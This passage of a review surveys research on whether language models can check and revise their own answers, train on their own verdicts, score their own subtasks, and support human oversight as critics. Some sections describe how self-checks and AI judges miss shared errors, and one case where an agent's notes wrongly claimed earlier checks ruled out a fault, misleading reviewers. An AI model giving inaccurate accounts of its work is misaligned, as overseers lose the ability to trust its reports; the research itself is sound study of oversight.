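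Whether revision helps depends partly on how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

where a is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. At an initial accuracy of 50%, revision helps if the recovery rate is higher than the harm rate. At 95%, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times as high.

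Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model, shows the effect on GSM8K. It corrected 27% of its wrong answers (27 of 99) and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones (31 of 1,220), yet it ended up with four fewer right answers. Many of its reasoning traces hit a length limit, so it might do better with a higher one.

Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5 points on GSM8K. But that model started at only 17.4%, while Jiang and colleagues measured 76.9% for the older Llama 3 8B. Something in Zhang's set-up probably lowered the score on the first attempt, leaving easy mistakes to fix in revision.

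Revision works best when the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answer wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points, because it corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%.

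Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same computation for fresh attempts, which can change the conclusion. In the 2023 study, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

Reasoning models already review their work before they answer, but this seldom changes the result. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models and found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed the previous answer, while usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), accuracy fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 points for GPT-5.2 after a separate second pass.

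Newer models still waver on questions whose answers have no clear check. For *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 decisions from research projects in which a senior scientist had corrected an AI agent's plan. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, read the project's records, chose between the original and corrected plans, and then reviewed their choice twice. The first review changed 422 of 2,480 choices from wrong to right and 302 from right to wrong, while the second corrected 264 and made 305 wrong. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, then fell to 42.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The study mainly included cases on which models' choices varied, so these figures do not describe research decisions in general, but they show that a second review can undo part of the first one's gain.

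Outside feedback makes correction easier because the model no longer has to detect the error, but it still has to act on the feedback. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could use a tool to test whether the links they cited worked. Only 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. Coding agents in *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) improved substantially when they retried a task with feedback from the first attempt. A third attempt added less, and some agents broke features that had been working.

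### Training on the model's own verdicts

A model that judges its answers well enough could also train on its own judgments. Qi and colleagues tested how close this comes to training with true answers. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from the slides on the study by Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

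The researchers gave Gemma 3 models puzzles about two or three people, without the solutions. Each model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and checked each one 16 times. Solutions that passed at least a set share of the checks, such as 60%, became preferred answers for DPO, and solutions that failed at least that share became rejected answers. In another version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and training used pairs in which it had rejected the earlier solution and accepted the revision. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles, with two to eight people, that the models solved.

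| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The second column of results gives the best of four thresholds, so it slightly overstates the benefit of training on the model's own verdicts. The 4B model still improved considerably, even though its judgment was initially poor. In a sample of 100 solutions, it approved 26 of the 50 right ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones before training. After one round of training, it approved 31 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so its judging improved even though DPO had trained only its answers.

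Further rounds brought smaller gains. The 4B model reached 44.1% after three rounds, and 44.8% when it trained on easy puzzles before harder ones. With true answers in place of its own verdicts, the same order brought it to 53.3%. Training on its own verdicts therefore produced about 62% of the improvement that true answers did.

The gap was much smaller for the 12B model, which gained 5.3 points from its own verdicts and revisions and 6.1 points from true answers. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to revise solutions. However, the comparison used only one round of training with true answers, on easy puzzles. More training with true answers added almost 7 points for the 4B model, so it might also raise the 12B model's 6.1-point gain and widen the gap.

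Most of the improvement came from more reliably reaching solutions the model could already find. After three rounds, the share of puzzles that the 4B model solved on a single attempt had risen by 13 percentage points, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%. This is the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues described. The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Training on the model's verdicts about general reasoning problems raised the 4B model's score on MATH-500 from 75.8% to 77.4%.

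### Agents that score their own subtasks

An agent that divides a job among copies of itself has to decide whether each copy has finished its part, often without a known answer to check against. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this. Before a copy starts on a subtask, the model writes a list of weighted criteria for success. It later scores the copy's work against that list, and the score becomes a reward in training. Because the model fixes the criteria in advance, it cannot adapt them to the copy's work.

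To train the criteria, the researchers ran the same subtask several times and used outside checks to find which runs had succeeded. They gave criteria a higher reward for ranking successful runs above failed ones. In a crafting game where a program can verify each subtask, agents trained on these self-assigned scores completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 73.1% for agents trained on scores from Kimi, a frontier model from another developer.

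The small model's scores were therefore at least as useful for training as the frontier model's, but the 1.7-point lead could be due to chance, since results varied between the three runs of each version. The comparison also favoured the small model, because only its criteria had been trained against verified outcomes. Before that training, its own scores led to 72.3%. A variant that also rewarded criteria for giving widely different scores, even if the better work didn't score higher, reached only 65.8%.

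In a second game, having the trained model pick the better of its own two attempts at each step raised success from 65.1% to 67.5%, about the same as when Kimi K3 picked. Without the special training, picking by the model's own scores gave no improvement. These results suggest that an agent can learn to judge subtasks if outside checks cover enough of them during training. But Lyu and colleagues tested one small model in two artificial environments, so the results don't show that agents can judge their own work on real software or research.

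### Consistency as a safeguard

When no outside check exists, a developer might prefer a model whose judgments agree with what it writes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this agreement in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* for 10 models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or drug interactions. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid.

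They then compared consistency with how often the models repeated errors from a collection that physicians had validated. More consistent models made more of these errors, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. They estimated that a 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raises the odds of an error by about 12%.

The result is a correlation across only ten models, though it is statistically significant (p = 0.036) when the analysis accounts for dependence between observations from the same model. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept, so some other difference between the models could explain the link. One possibility is a tendency to approve, which would raise consistency on many of the tests and might also make a model less careful in clinical cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig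 acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

The study gives developers no reason to treat consistency as a sign of safety, though it also does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. A model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when writing and when judging is perfectly consistent. Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment supports this caution, because training Gemma to agree with itself made it worse at both tasks on trivia.

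### AI feedback in alignment training

Constitutional AI and related methods use a model's judgments to decide which behaviour to train. If the solver in the opening example trained on every answer it accepted, about 27% of its training examples would be wrong. Random labelling mistakes would partly cancel out over many examples, but repeated mistakes push the model in the same direction. For example, a model that shares a common misconception would state it and approve it, and a larger training set would only reinforce it.

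Adding judges may not solve this problem. In reinforcement learning, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a single verifier's errors on several attempts at the same prompt are correlated. If the verifier misjudges all of them in the same way, the model learns nothing from the prompt, just as when a judge approves every answer. According to the paper, a majority vote among verifiers does not remove this correlation, because the correlation is between attempts rather than between verifiers.

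AI feedback is more trustworthy when the judge can check a rule in the text itself, such as whether an answer includes instructions for violence, than when it must decide whether a claim is true or an argument is sound. In the second case, the judge may share the writer's mistake. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk but does not remove it, because models from different families make some of the same errors. Developers can measure the remaining risk by having people or programs verify a random sample of the answers the judge approved, since any errors it missed will be among them.

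### Human oversight and trained critics

The same problem arises when people use a model's critique to decide what to review. In the opening example, the self-check rejects 6 of the 30 wrong answers, along with 3 or 4 right ones. A reviewer who reads only the rejected answers will miss the other 24 errors. With the verifier from another family, the reviewer would see 18 of the 30.

Self-checks save even less work when right answers are rare. If only 5% of a model's solutions to very hard problems are right, an expert with no filter reads an average of 20 solutions for each right one. The expert reads 17 with a filter that has the self-check's acceptance rates, and 9 with the outside verifier.

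A model's account of its own work can also mislead whoever reads it. In one of the *Sci∏vot* cases, a small model scored zero on a set of coding tests because the scoring program had skipped a step. The agent had written in its notes that earlier checks ruled out such a fault, so it planned to switch to a larger model. Claude Opus 5 accepted this plan at first, questioned the scoring program on its first review, and returned to the plan on its second. Across all the cases, models chose correctly 55.8% of the time without the project's records and 39.2% with them. Young researchers new to the projects chose correctly 73.4% of the time with the records and an AI assistant, so people can do much better with the same records, but nobody tested how they would have done without them.

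The main reply to these worries is that developers can train critics. In both self-trained verification and DeepSeekMath-V2, training made models much better at judging their own work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) shows that dividing the task also helps. A model first searches a solution, as a whole and in parts, for possible errors. It then judges separately whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The second step is easier because the model only has to assess one specific objection at a time.

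Researchers measured what share of invalid solutions a system could reject while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. On 100 problems from the Putnam competition, a system using repeated verdicts from the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 38% of the invalid solutions. Dividing the task into two steps raised this to 70%, and training the second step raised it to 90%. Across three benchmarks, the two-step method reduced the number of invalid solutions left for experts to read by 46% on average, or by 57% with training. The savings may be smaller in practice, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using solutions whose validity they already knew.

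The method also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in each of 11 mathematical preprints from the company. A specific objection gives a human expert something to check, so this kind of critic can be useful even if some of its objections are wrong. Its approval is less useful, because the trained version still passed 38% of the invalid solutions to research-level problems with the same 5% limit.
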